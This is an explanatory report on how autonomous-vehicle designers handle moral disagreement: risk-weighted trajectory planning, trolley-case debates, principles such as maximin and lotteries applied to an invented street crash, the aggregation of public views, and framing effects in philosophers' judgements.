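# Disagreement about the ethics of autonomous vehicles, and how designers can act on conflicting expert and public views

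## What has to be decided, and the kinds of disagreement designers meet

An autonomous vehicle is one whose software drives for at least part of a journey without a human driver. Such vehicles already carry the public, and the American operator Waymo reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). The ethics of autonomous vehicles concerns how the software should behave when road users' interests conflict. Much of it is about risk distribution, meaning how a driving policy divides the chance and severity of harm among passengers and other road users. For example, a car that gives a cyclist more room may have to move closer to oncoming traffic.

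Philosophers, engineers and members of the public disagree about which distribution is right, but the people who write the software still have to pick one. Many proposals would have them collect people's views and aggregate them, which means using some procedure to turn many people's judgements into one collective judgement. Aggregation sometimes produces an answer that the losing side has reason to accept, but it can also impose one group's answer on everybody. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the software decides and exactly what people disagreed about.

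### From sensors to a steering command

Engineers have traditionally divided the driving task into four subsystems, which the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception identifies what is around the car. In Waymo's vehicles, cameras read signs and traffic lights, lidar (laser ranging) measures three-dimensional shape, and radar tracks speed through rain and fog. The vehicles also use a detailed stored map. Prediction estimates where each pedestrian, cyclist and car may go in the next few seconds. Planning chooses a trajectory (a path and the speeds along it), and control turns that trajectory into steering and braking.

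Most of the ethical questions arise in planning. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner with open code, so anyone can inspect its steps.

1. The planner generates many candidate trajectories. For each one it assigns every nearby road user a risk, the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it, on a scale from 0 to 1.
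2. It sorts the candidates into validity levels. A candidate that exceeds a fixed "maximum acceptable risk" drops to a lower level, and the planner may use it only if nothing better exists.
3. It gives each candidate in the best available level a cost, which is the sum of a risk cost, a comfort cost and a mobility cost (roughly, lost time).
4. It executes the cheapest candidate, then starts again at the next time step.

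The outcome of the third step depends on the weights. Suppose a car is behind a slow cyclist. In this made-up example, overtaking has penalties of 3 for risk, 1 for comfort and 0 for mobility, while waiting has penalties of 1, 0 and 4. With equal weights, overtaking totals 4 and waiting totals 5, so the car overtakes. Doubling the weight on risk changes the totals to 7 and 6, so the car waits. The engineer can't find the correct weight by measuring the road.

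To score a trajectory's risk, designers also have to decide how one person's risk compares with another's. Suppose one trajectory gives the passenger a risk of 2 and the cyclist 8, and another gives each of them 6. The first has the lower average, but the second is more equal. Geisslinger and colleagues include both considerations in a weighted sum. They add a term for the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and discount the risk to people who bring danger on themselves. They also made judgements when estimating harm, leaving out age and gender and declining to rank death against a lifelong injury.

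The setting that determines whose risk a car minimises can move risk from one group of people to another, at least in simulation. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, ran one planner through 683 simulated scenes at junctions, merges and on a highway, changing only that setting. The "egoistic" car counted only danger to itself, the "altruistic" car counted only danger to others, and the "collective" car averaged the two. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of the traffic, while the other two stopped and let another vehicle pass. Across the scenes, the collective setting raised the car's own risk by about 7 to 9 percent compared with the egoistic one, and cut the risk to each other road user by 8 to 22 percent. These percentages may not carry over to real streets, because the other vehicles in the simulation did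 not react to the car and the researchers set by hand how well those vehicles could anticipate it.

The weight given to each competing goal is harder to find in newer systems. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), another survey, describes an industry-wide shift from rule-based modules towards large neural networks trained on recorded driving. In such a network, there may be no line of code that sets the value of a cyclist's safety. That value depends on the driving engineers choose as examples and the behaviour they reward. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its driving model in simulation with rewards and penalties, and a second model, the Critic, evaluates the results for safety, obedience to traffic law, smoothness and comfort. Someone still has to decide how much hard braking to accept for a wider margin around a pedestrian.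 A separate layer in the car checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that rivals' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). That argument is about safety, but it also matters for ethics because the public can only dispute a trade-off it can find.

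### Ordinary driving, broken rules and rare crashes

Lawmakers made some of these trade-offs long before driving software existed. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that setting a speed limit or a minimum following distance already means weighing risk against the flow of traffic. With automation, one decision covers a whole fleet. *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (Himmelreich, 2020) gives the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic in countries that drive on the right. The risk of any single turn is negligible, but over a large fleet the turns add up to a significant number of expected injuries. A designer could avoid these turns by routing cars around the block, but journeys would take longer.

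Speed near pedestrians raises the same problem. In *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars* (The Conversation), Himmelreich recalls his surprise that a group of automotive engineers he joined at Stanford spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk. If parked vans block the view, the car can slow down every time and delay everyone behind it, or keep its speed and risk hitting a child who steps out.

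In some cases, obeying the law seems to produce the worse result. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) presented 18 experts with one such case. A car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half the car's speed. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it. Should the car cross the lines? During their work on self-driving vehicles, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which review the law in Britain, also asked the public whether such a vehicle should ever mount the pavement or exceed the speed limit, and when it might edge forward through pedestrians.

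Crash dilemmas are the rarest of these decisions and the most famous. In a crash dilemma, every available manoeuvre harms or endangers someone, so the choice determines who bears the harm. Some engineers would avoid the question by having the car always brake hard in its lane. Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, reply that always braking is also a policy that needs a defence. They ask whether people would accept it if the car hit a child in the road when it could have swerved into a wall.

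### One road case and three families of moral theory

Robinson and colleagues also describe what this report calls the swerving-car case, which is useful for comparing moral theories. An autonomous vehicle is on a two-way road in an area full of pedestrians when an oncoming human-driven car swerves into its lane. The vehicle brakes, but too late to avoid a collision. It can stay in its lane and take the head-on impact, which may be worst for its own passenger. It can steer into the opposite lane and hit another oncoming car, whose occupants had no part in the emergency. Or it can steer towards the pavement, which is safer for the passenger but puts a pedestrian in great danger.

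A utilitarian judges actions by their consequences and wants the least expected harm overall, counting everyone's harm equally. In the swerving-car case, she needs injury estimates for all three manoeuvres, and she would accept swerving onto the pavement if that had the lowest estimate.

A deontologist holds that duties and rights limit what anyone may do to bring about a good result. On a common version of this view, the car may not steer at an uninvolved pedestrian to spare its passenger, so it should brake in its lane even if doing so causes more total harm.

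A virtue ethicist asks how a person of good character, someone careful, considerate and brave, would drive. Such a driver would already have slowed down on a street full of pedestrians and would not save herself by aiming at one of them.

Labelling views by moral theory can mislead. Suryana and colleagues classify the Moral Machine, a huge online survey about crash choices, under virtue ethics, which is odd because the survey asked people to choose between outcomes. Even if everyone agreed on a label, designers would still have to choose a driving policy. Himmelreich doubts that engineers should deduce one from any moral theory. He argues that nobody has established which theory is correct, and that even a correct one would leave open how much freedom people should have to act on their own convictions.

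### Why the answers conflict

Suppose a designer asks 200 people about the swerving-car case, and half say "stay in lane" while half say "swerve". This split can have several causes, and what the designer should do next depends on the cause.

Disagreement may come from different beliefs about the facts. Two engineers may both want as few serious injuries as possible, but one thinks a belted passenger will usually survive a head-on impact after hard braking, and the other doesn't. They need crash data to settle this, and a vote would be a poor substitute. Geisslinger and colleagues used such data, fitting their harm model to records of American crashes so that it estimates the chance of serious injury from the masses, speeds and angle of the colliding parties.

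Two people who accept the same injury estimates can still disagree about values. One may want the lowest total harm, while the other refuses to endanger a bystander for a passenger's sake. More crash tests would not settle this disagreement. Himmelreich argues that social science can reveal such disagreements and measure their size but gives little guidance on resolving them. He borrows from political philosophy the idea of reasonable pluralism, that people who think carefully will often disagree for good reasons. They need a procedure that both sides can regard as fair, run by someone with the authority to run it. He does not conclude that every recorded preference deserves a place in the software. For example, studies suggest that drivers' willingness to yield at a crosswalk can vary with the pedestrian's race, and few people would want a car to copy that behavior.

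The way a question is framed can also create disagreement. "Should the car protect its passenger?" and "Should the car drive at a pedestrian?" may describe the same manoeuvre, but many people would presumably say yes to one and no to the other. Robinson and colleagues illustrate the effect of context with two thought experiments. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker and spares five, but most would also condemn a surgeon who killed one healthy person to provide organs for five patients. Robinson and colleagues treat the two problems as equivalent at their core. Many philosophers would object that the surgeon uses the victim as a means and the person at the switch does not, so people who answer differently when the wording changes are not necessarily making a mistake. Designers can ask better questions by stating the same risks in several ways, varying one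 feature at a time, and seeing which differences remain.

Finally, one person's answers can conflict across questions, wordings or dates, which is called within-person inconsistency. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would hurry, while one that learned from a questionnaire would save energy, and a designer could argue that either follows her true view. Surveying more people will not resolve this conflict. A sensible first step is to show her both preferences and ask which one she stands by. If she is still torn, the accurate record is that she is undecided, and anyone who converts her answers into a single number is adding their own judgement.

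### Whose views count, how to measure them, and how to combine them

Seth Baum argues that society's views can be aggregated in many ways, so there is no single aggregate view for a machine to discover. The designer selects among the possible aggregates by making three choices, which Baum calls standing, measurement and aggregation.

Designers have to decide who has standing, meaning whose views go into the process. Passengers gain from a fast car, while almost everyone else gains from a slower one that uses less energy. Baum cites research in which programming alone changed an autonomous vehicle's energy efficiency per mile by 13 percent. If the car learns its driving style from its occupants, the people who breathe its exhaust have no standing. Children and future generations are harder to include, though they will live with the results. Governments also have to decide whose views to include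 when they consult. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British consultation on the safety principles for authorising self-driving vehicles, invites responses from businesses, local authorities and any member of the public, and requires no technical expertise. In practice, people with a strong interest are the most likely to reply.

Measurement means finding out what each of those people thinks. They can vote, answer a survey or drive while the software records them, and these methods can give different results. Baum's starkest evidence concerns time preference, the rate at which people discount future gains and losses relative to present ones. A review of 41 studies found annual rates from minus 6 percent, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it does not matter at all. Some of that spread reflects what the studies asked about, such as money or health, but Baum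 attributes much of it to how researchers measured the rates. A designer could therefore choose a method that favors a fast car or one that favors a fuel-efficient car.

The last choice is how to aggregate the measured views into one. Suppose 100 residents are deciding how fast cars should pass a school. Sixty mildly prefer the higher speed and forty are strongly against it. A majority vote gives the higher speed. Weighing strength of feeling may give the lower one, but it requires a common scale for comparing different people's feelings. Some views can't be placed on any scale. Baum imagines one person who would absolutely forbid heavy pollution and another who would absolutely forbid any limit on how people drive. No trade-off between those two positions respects both.

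Someone has to make these choices before the process can start, so designers cannot leave them to the process. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began with men voting on whether women could vote. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) reach a similar conclusion more formally in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They argue that combining people's preferences moves the moral reasoning about how to weigh considerations against each other, rather than replacing it. That reasoning often ends up where nobody can see it, such as inside a learned model.

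Seth Baum argues that this weakens the case for building machines on society's views and strengthens the case for designers choosing an ethical view directly. The second conclusion is less convincing than the first. As Baum acknowledges, a designer who programs in her own theory also makes a decision about standing, by giving it only to herself. Every procedure needs some starting choice, but some are much easier to defend than others. A company would struggle to defend surveying only its customers about the swerving-car case, because the survey would include passengers and leave out pedestrians.

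## Philosophical argument: what ethicists disagree about

Philosophers have argued about driverless cars for more than a decade, and they still disagree about which principle should govern a car that cannot avoid endangering someone. They also disagree about whether the thought experiments they use to compare principles are very relevant to cars. Without a proof of which crash policy is right, designers have more reason to collect people's opinions.

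### Whether trolley cases bear on driverless cars

Most of these thought experiments descend from one in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one person. Most people think the bystander may divert it. In a version called Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a bridge so that he blocks the trolley. Most people think that is wrong, although it also sacrifices one person to save five. The trolley problem is to explain this difference. A driverless car would face a trolley case if it had two options, could predict exactly what each would lead to, and could not protect everyone.

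In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) warned against relying on the analogy with the trolley problem. The bystander decides alone and in seconds, while engineers, lawyers and regulators settle a car's behaviour together, long before any crash. The bystander also knows who will live and who will die, while a car has only estimates. Their third concern is responsibility. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls that students often ask whether they would go to jail for pushing the man, and teachers tell them to set the question aside. Legal responsibility could not be set aside in 2018, when an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. Nyholm also draws on the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm to point out that the people on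 the tracks are all equally innocent, but in traffic one person's recklessness often creates the danger, and it may be fair for that person to bear more of the risk.

The point about time arguably helps the other side, because someone writing a policy months ahead can reflect on imaginary cases and a person at a switch can't. The points about certainty and responsibility are harder to dismiss.

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, raises a more basic doubt about whether a car could ever be in a trolley case. A car moving too fast to avoid a crash would probably also be moving too fast to choose whom it hit. Rebecca Davnall reaches a similar conclusion from vehicle dynamics in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*. She argues that a car's best option in all these supposed dilemmas is to make the most effective emergency stop it can. Himmelreich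 would rather have ethicists study everyday situations such as left turns and blind crosswalks.

The philosopher Allen Wood's general complaint about trolley cases fits this view. According to Nyholm, Wood sided with the novelist Dorothy Allison, who refused to say whether a single lifeboat should go to five people or to one, and asked why there weren't more lifeboats. For an autonomous vehicle, the equivalent question is why it was going so fast past a row of parked vans.

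Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, thinks real dilemmas are possible, for example when a bus swerves into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge, but his main argument doesn't depend on this. He compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which is informative about real gases even though it assumes particles that take up no space. Trolley cases similarly reduce a situation to a few features so that philosophers can see which ones affect what is permissible.

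Keeling's example is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car can either brake, letting him kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving them. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks the car is morally permitted to brake, and infers that there is a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it, in real crashes as well as imaginary ones.

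He answers the point about certainty with the standard model of decisions under risk. The car assigns a credence, cr(ωᵢ), to each way the world might be (the pedestrian steps out, or she doesn't). For each action, it multiplies each credence by the moral value of the outcome, u(xᵢ), and adds the results. It then takes the action with the highest total, Σ cr(ωᵢ)u(xᵢ). The credences account for uncertainty, but the calculation also requires moral values, which trolley cases help to set.

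That reply works only if moral reasons weaken in proportion to probability, so that the reason against killing has a millionth of its usual force when the chance of death is one in a million. It isn't obvious that they do. Many people who would never kill a bystander to save five patients accept ambulances that drive fast and slightly endanger everyone on the street. The comparison with gases also has a weakness, because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law, but nobody can make a similar measurement for moral judgements.

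Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, agrees with Keeling that a principle explaining and justifying people's verdicts on trolley cases would probably apply to cars as well. But he doubts that anyone will find one, because decades of work have produced no proposal that persuades most philosophers, and some of the verdicts look arbitrary. Most people condemn pushing the man off the footbridge, but a majority approved when the psychologist Joshua Greene changed the scenario so that a switch dropped him through a trapdoor. It is hard to imagine a moral reason for treating the two cases differently.

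Königs concludes that people's reactions to crash cases are probably unreliable too, since the subject is so similar. He would start from more general judgements, such as that killing fewer people is better than killing more, or that people in cars should not shift risk onto cyclists and pedestrians. His conclusion would weaken the motorcyclist argument, which rests on a reaction to one case, and the moral authority of public surveys about crashes, which the philosopher John Harris attacks on other grounds.

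One objection is that general judgements may only be summaries of many reactions to particular cases. Königs replies that reactions to trolley and crash cases would be a tiny share of these, so errors in them would not make the general judgements unreliable. This seems right, but he accepts that his general judgements also conflict with each other, so we still need some way to choose between them.

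Hölzer (2025), reviewing a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair in *Enter Technico*, draws a more practical conclusion from the same stalemate. Paulo and Kirchmair defend trolley cases and offer a road version of Footbridge. An empty car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to send a small occupied car into its path. They think it is permissible to redirect a car away from a larger group but not to sacrifice the small car's passenger, and they admit that no explanation of this difference has convinced many philosophers. Hölzer notes that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the bystander at the switch, later gave up her view that the bystander may turn the trolley. If the intuition behind redirecting has so little support, he argues, engineers could stop treating redirecting as an option, and cars should brake by default.

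Trolley cases therefore look like a poor source of instructions for a car. Keeling himself concedes that no car could follow an algorithm that takes them as inputs. The cases are still useful for showing that principles that sound compatible would have a car do different things.

### One crash under several principles

Suppose a driverless car is carrying one passenger down a city street when four people step out from behind a parked vehicle, too close for the car to stop. It can brake in its lane and hit them, swerve into a wall and probably kill the passenger, or swerve across the pavement into a café where one customer is sitting. The survival chances for braking and for hitting the wall come from an example described in *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions. The café and its numbers are an invented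 addition.

| | Brake in lane | Swerve into wall | Swerve into café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's chance of survival | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Each pedestrian's chance | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Café customer's chance | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Expected deaths | 3.82 | 1.04 | 1.01 |

A designer who wants to **minimise expected harm**, counting only deaths, adds up everyone's chance of dying. Braking gives each of the four pedestrians a 0.95 chance of death, and the passenger and the customer 0.01 each, for a total of 3.82. Driving into the café has the lowest total, so the car does that. This principle is attractive because it gives a person who doesn't know which of the six she will be the best chance of living, about 83 percent, compared with 36 percent if the car brakes. The drawback is that the customer probably dies because of a difference of 0.03 expected deaths, which is almost certainly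 smaller than the error in the estimates.

**Maximin.** In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben proposed an alternative procedure based on maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. The political philosopher John Rawls argued that people would accept this rule from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society.

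1. For each action, find the lowest survival chance that anyone would have.
2. Take the action for which that lowest chance is highest.
3. If actions tie, disregard the tied values and compare the next-lowest ones. If the tie never breaks, choose at random.

The lowest chances of survival here are 0.05 for braking, 0.01 for the wall and 0.04 for the café. Braking has the highest of these, so the car brakes and hits the four pedestrians, with almost four times as many expected deaths as under either alternative. Philosophical Disquisitions reports Leben's reply to the complaint that this is counterintuitive. Leben argues that any moral rule will produce some disturbing results if a machine follows it consistently, and that people who really didn't know who they would be might prefer maximin.

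Keeling disputes that last claim in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). His argument uses the Archimedean property, a standard assumption about rational choice. If A is better than B and B is better than C, there must be some chance of C so small that a gamble between A and C is better than B for certain. In the crash, A is a 0.99 chance of survival, B is a 0.05 chance, and C is a 0.01 chance. With a thousand pedestrians in the road, a person behind the veil would have roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the passenger, so swerving into the wall would be an excellent gamble. Maximin still has the car brake. The objection is strong because it relies on the same bargaining situation that is supposed to justify the algorithm.

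Maximin also has the odd result that giving the victims a slight chance of survival changes which people the car hits. If the survival probabilities of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.05 were exactly zero, and those of 0.99 were exactly one, all three actions would tie on their worst-off person. Leximin, economists' usual tie-break, would then compare the second-worst-off person, and the car would swerve.

A real car would have trouble filling in the table because, as Keeling points out, it may be unable to determine how many people are involved, let alone their survival chances. Suppose a small child with a 0.005 chance of surviving the impact is standing unseen behind the four pedestrians. If the car had detected the child, braking would have had the lowest minimum survival chance of the three options, and maximin would have sent the car into the café. Hölzer notes that children are harder for sensors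 to detect because they are small.

Another worry is that maximin favors whoever is more likely to die, so people might gain by protecting themselves less. In this example, the car spares its passenger because hitting the wall is slightly deadlier than being hit by the car. Philosophical Disquisitions argues that this incentive is overstated, since such crashes are rare and seat belts help in all the others.

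A designer can also favour the worst-off without giving them absolute priority. In *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson defends the idea that an increase in a person's chance of survival matters less morally the higher that chance already is. One simple way to apply this is to add up the square roots of the survival chances. Braking then scores 2.88, the wall 5.07 and the café 5.17, so the car again goes into the café. Because the number of people still counts, this view avoids the worst of maximin's results.

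**Equal chances.** The philosopher John Taurek denied that we should decide whom to save by counting lives, and recommended tossing a coin. In the street case, a three-way lottery would give each action a one-in-three chance. Everyone's chance of survival would then be between 66 and 68 percent, about as equal as the situation allows, with 1.96 expected deaths. *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases* (Saunders, 2009) defends a compromise in which larger groups get better odds. If the café weren't there, the four pedestrians might get a four-in-five chance and the passenger one in five. Either lottery gives every person some chance, which minimising harm does not. But the family of a dead café customer might find a random number a poor explanation, especially if the car had a less deadly option.

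**Protecting uninvolved people.** Hübner and White's *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018) borrows the early trolley literature's distinction between people who are involved in a traffic situation and people who aren't. The passenger and the pedestrians are involved, but the customer having coffee isn't, so the car must not drive into the café. This doesn't settle the choice between the other two actions, but if the designer then minimises deaths, the car hits the wall.

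Many people would probably be more comfortable with that answer than with sending the car into the café, but the principle needs limits. Suppose the customer had a 0.90 chance of surviving the swerve. Swerving into the café would then cause 0.15 expected deaths, and a strict ban would still require the car to drive its passenger into the wall to spare the customer a one-in-ten risk. Taken literally, the ban would rule out all driving, since any moving car puts people on the pavement at some risk. Königs also notes that Hübner and White themselves acknowledge that it is hard to say exactly who is involved.

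**Duties of care and rules of the road.** In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) argues that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without imposing risks on others. He reaches this conclusion even assuming that the bystander should divert the trolley, because moral and legal responsibilities are already divided among road users. If the passenger counts as one of the others, the car should brake rather than swerve when swerving would endanger the passenger. Engineers can test such a rule easily, and pedestrians can predict what the car will do. But the rule would result in 3.82 expected deaths where 1.04 were possible, and it needs a threshold for acceptable risk because almost every swerve puts somebody at a little risk.

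Someone might defend braking, despite the extra deaths, by saying that the pedestrians were careless. If a careless pedestrian's death has weight w and everyone else's has weight 1, then, leaving the café aside, the weighted expected deaths are 0.02 + 3.8w for braking and 1 + 0.04w for steering into the wall. Braking is better only if w is below about 0.26. A designer would have to count a pedestrian's death as roughly a quarter of a passenger's because the pedestrian stepped out without looking. That seems far too harsh, particularly if one of the four is a child. Braking could still be right, but it would need a different justification, such as predictability or a right not to have cars steered at people.

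The next table compares the verdicts, first under the original estimates and then with two of them swapped, so that the pedestrians have a 0.01 chance of surviving if the car brakes and the passenger has a 0.05 chance of surviving if it hits the wall.

| Principle | Original numbers | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | Café | Wall |
| Maximin | Brake | Wall |
| Equal lottery | One chance in three each | One chance in three each |
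| Fewest deaths, uninvolved people off limits | Wall | Wall |
| No swerve that endangers others | Brake | Brake |

Maximin and the rule against swerving lead to the same choice with the original numbers, but for unrelated reasons, and a change of four percentage points is enough to make their choices differ. Minimising deaths is just as sensitive to the estimates, but errors in them do less harm. When its choice switches from the café to the wall, the expected number of deaths hardly changes, whereas maximin's switch from braking to the wall cuts it from 3.82 to 1.00. A designer who distrusts her injury estimates therefore has a reason to avoid maximin. She also has some reason to prefer a fixed rule, if she can accept the extra deaths in cases like this one.

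### Whether disagreement makes every choice unacceptable

Mirnig's *What's the Matter with Vehicle Automation Ethics* describes an impasse in which every outcome a designer could choose in a dilemma harms somebody, so no choice looks satisfactory. Some people think the disagreement itself offers a way out, because if people will also never agree on which harm is justified, it may seem to follow that no car should carry software that chooses between harms.

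This argument proves too much. Hübner and White observe that a car will react somehow in an unavoidable accident, whether its programmers planned the reaction or it results from the general control system. The argument could still support delaying the cars altogether, but human drivers also crash, and there is no consensus on what those drivers should do either.

Himmelreich argues that a car's values need broad acceptance in society, and that a policy drawn from contested moral principles is unlikely to get it. Keeling agrees that broad acceptance is necessary but says it is not enough, because a popular policy can still be immoral. He adds that people accept many laws with moral foundations, such as the law against theft. Acceptance also requires less than agreement, since people regularly live with rules they would have written differently. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving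 and Public Reason*, look for political solutions that suit citizens with incompatible moral outlooks.

A more modest version of the argument concerns only what a car must never do, rather than the right solution. This is more promising, since people who disagree about the best option may still agree about the worst. The Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, a British roads charity, describes workshops and surveys that found broad support for several "ethical red lines", including that self-driving vehicles should not take risks to save time and should protect all road users equally.

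These lines settle less than they appear to. Any car that passes a parked van at more than walking pace takes some risk to save time. "Equally" could mean counting each death the same, which sends the car into the café, or giving everyone the same chance, which calls for a lottery. On the more specific question of road rules, workshop participants strongly suggested that the vehicles must always obey them, while survey respondents preferred breaking a rule to causing an injury.

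Each of the three actions in the street case follows from at least one serious moral principle. Prohibitions can rule out options that are bad on every view, presumably including speeding up towards the pedestrians, which no designer was considering. The designer must still choose among the remaining options by some other means, perhaps by weighting each moral theory by her confidence in it.

Philosophical argument can clarify what the designer would be giving up with each choice. Braking leads to 2.78 more expected deaths than choosing the wall, and choosing the café prevents 0.03 expected deaths by aiming the car at a stranger. But argument can't establish how many ethicists would accept either trade. Learning that requires asking them, because counting journal articles would be misleading. A philosopher who thinks that cars should obviously just brake has little reason to write a paper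 about it, while an unusual algorithm can attract a whole series of replies.

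## Questionnaires, interviews and scoring panels with experts

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, an online questionnaire that is the nearest thing to a census of philosophers. 1,785 English-speaking philosophers responded, and two of the 100 questions were about trolleys. About 63 percent said that a bystander should divert the trolley towards one person to save five, and about 13 percent said that he shouldn't. In Footbridge, where saving the five requires pushing a man off a bridge, about 22 percent were in favour of pushing him and 56 percent were against. The remaining respondents gave other answers, such as that they were undecided or that the question was unclear.

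The first figure is evidence against Hölzer's suggestion that the intuition behind redirecting has little support, although a count of opinions can't provide the justification he finds missing. A designer can't infer from it that the philosophers would send the car into the café in the street case. Both cases involve redirecting a danger from several people to one, but diverting the trolley saves four lives for certain, whereas choosing the café over the wall reduces expected deaths by 0.03, and the philosophers weren't asked about a margin that small.

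The wording of the trolley item limits what its figures can show. According to PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, the item asks what one "ought" to do. Much of the literature is about what the bystander may do, and a philosopher who thinks that diverting the trolley is allowed but not required has no obvious answer to choose. On another item, about moral theory, virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism (the family that includes utilitarianism) each attracted roughly a third of respondents, so the profession has no favourite theory for a designer to adopt.

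### Whether philosophers' verdicts are stable

A majority view among experts is stronger evidence if the same experts would give the same answers with the questions in a different order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* by showing moral cases in varying orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Some cases differed in whether a harm was a means or a side effect, and some in whether a person acted or failed to act. Others involved moral luck, where two people behave identically but only one causes harm. Changing the order shifted judgements by a similar amount in all three groups.

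The order of the cases also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is a problem for Königs, who would distrust reactions to crash cases and start from more general judgements, because a general judgement may partly depend on which case someone read first. It doesn't refute him, because the principles in the experiment were closely tied to the puzzle cases, and the belief that fewer deaths are better than more is presumably much harder to change.

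A second experiment, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), tested the effects of wording as well as order. It used trolley cases and a version of a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the original problem, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the certain programme when its outcome is described as 200 people being saved, but choose the gamble when the same outcome is described as 400 people dying.

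Philosophers were no less susceptible to the order and wording of cases than academics from other fields. Some participants were made to wait before answering and encouraged to consider other versions and descriptions of the case, but this didn't reduce the effects. Specialists in ethics did no better, and neither did people who said they already had a stable opinion.

The same effects can affect answers to questions about cars. In the street case, a car that steers into the wall saves about four pedestrians and kills its passenger. Whoever writes the questionnaire has to decide which of these outcomes to mention first and whether to call the passenger "you". Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) compared moral questions addressed to "you" with the same questions about somebody else. The change shifted the answers of philosophers and non-philosophers in opposite directions.

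Some philosophers have replied with the "expertise defence", which holds that their training protects them from irrelevant influences that sway other people. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann say this is relatively easy to test by checking whether the irrelevant changes that influence laypeople also influence experts. They tested ethicists and laypeople for five known biases. The ethicists also showed some of the biases, but they did slightly better than laypeople in some cases.

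On this evidence, a designer has little reason to give a philosopher's reaction to a crash case much more weight than anyone else's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a panel of 100 ethicists approves a swerving rule by 56 votes to 44 when the questionnaire describes the pedestrians first, but rejects it by 53 to 47 when the questionnaire describes the passenger first. The panel's verdict then depends on the order of the descriptions.

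Philosophers' arguments are different, because a reader can check an argument without trusting the person who made it. The order in which Keeling first met the cases doesn't affect how good his objection to maximin is. It therefore makes sense to ask ethicists to look for hidden assumptions and bad consequences in a proposed policy, and to be more cautious about asking them to vote. If they do vote, the organisers can randomise the order of the cases, describe each option both as lives saved and as lives lost, and rely only on majorities that persist across the versions.

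### A school run and a trip to the vet

None of those experiments involved ordinary driving. For *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) recruited people with at least a master's degree in philosophy through a mailing list and university departments in the United States and Canada. Of the 306 who finished the questionnaire, the researchers removed 32 who had given the same score throughout a set of questions, leaving 274.

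Pflanzer and colleagues tested a model in which moral judgement has three ingredients: the agent's character, the deed, and its consequences. They wrote two stories about drivers and varied each ingredient separately, which gave eight versions of each story. In one, a caring or abusive parent rushing a child to school comes to a yellow light and either stops or speeds up to beat the red. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In the other, a man driving his disabled mother's cat to an animal hospital either obeys or ignores a stop sign. Each philosopher read one randomly chosen version of each story and rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was on a scale from 1 to 10.

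Following the rules raised the average rating the most, by 2.7 points. Good character raised it by about 2.1 points and a good outcome by 1.1.

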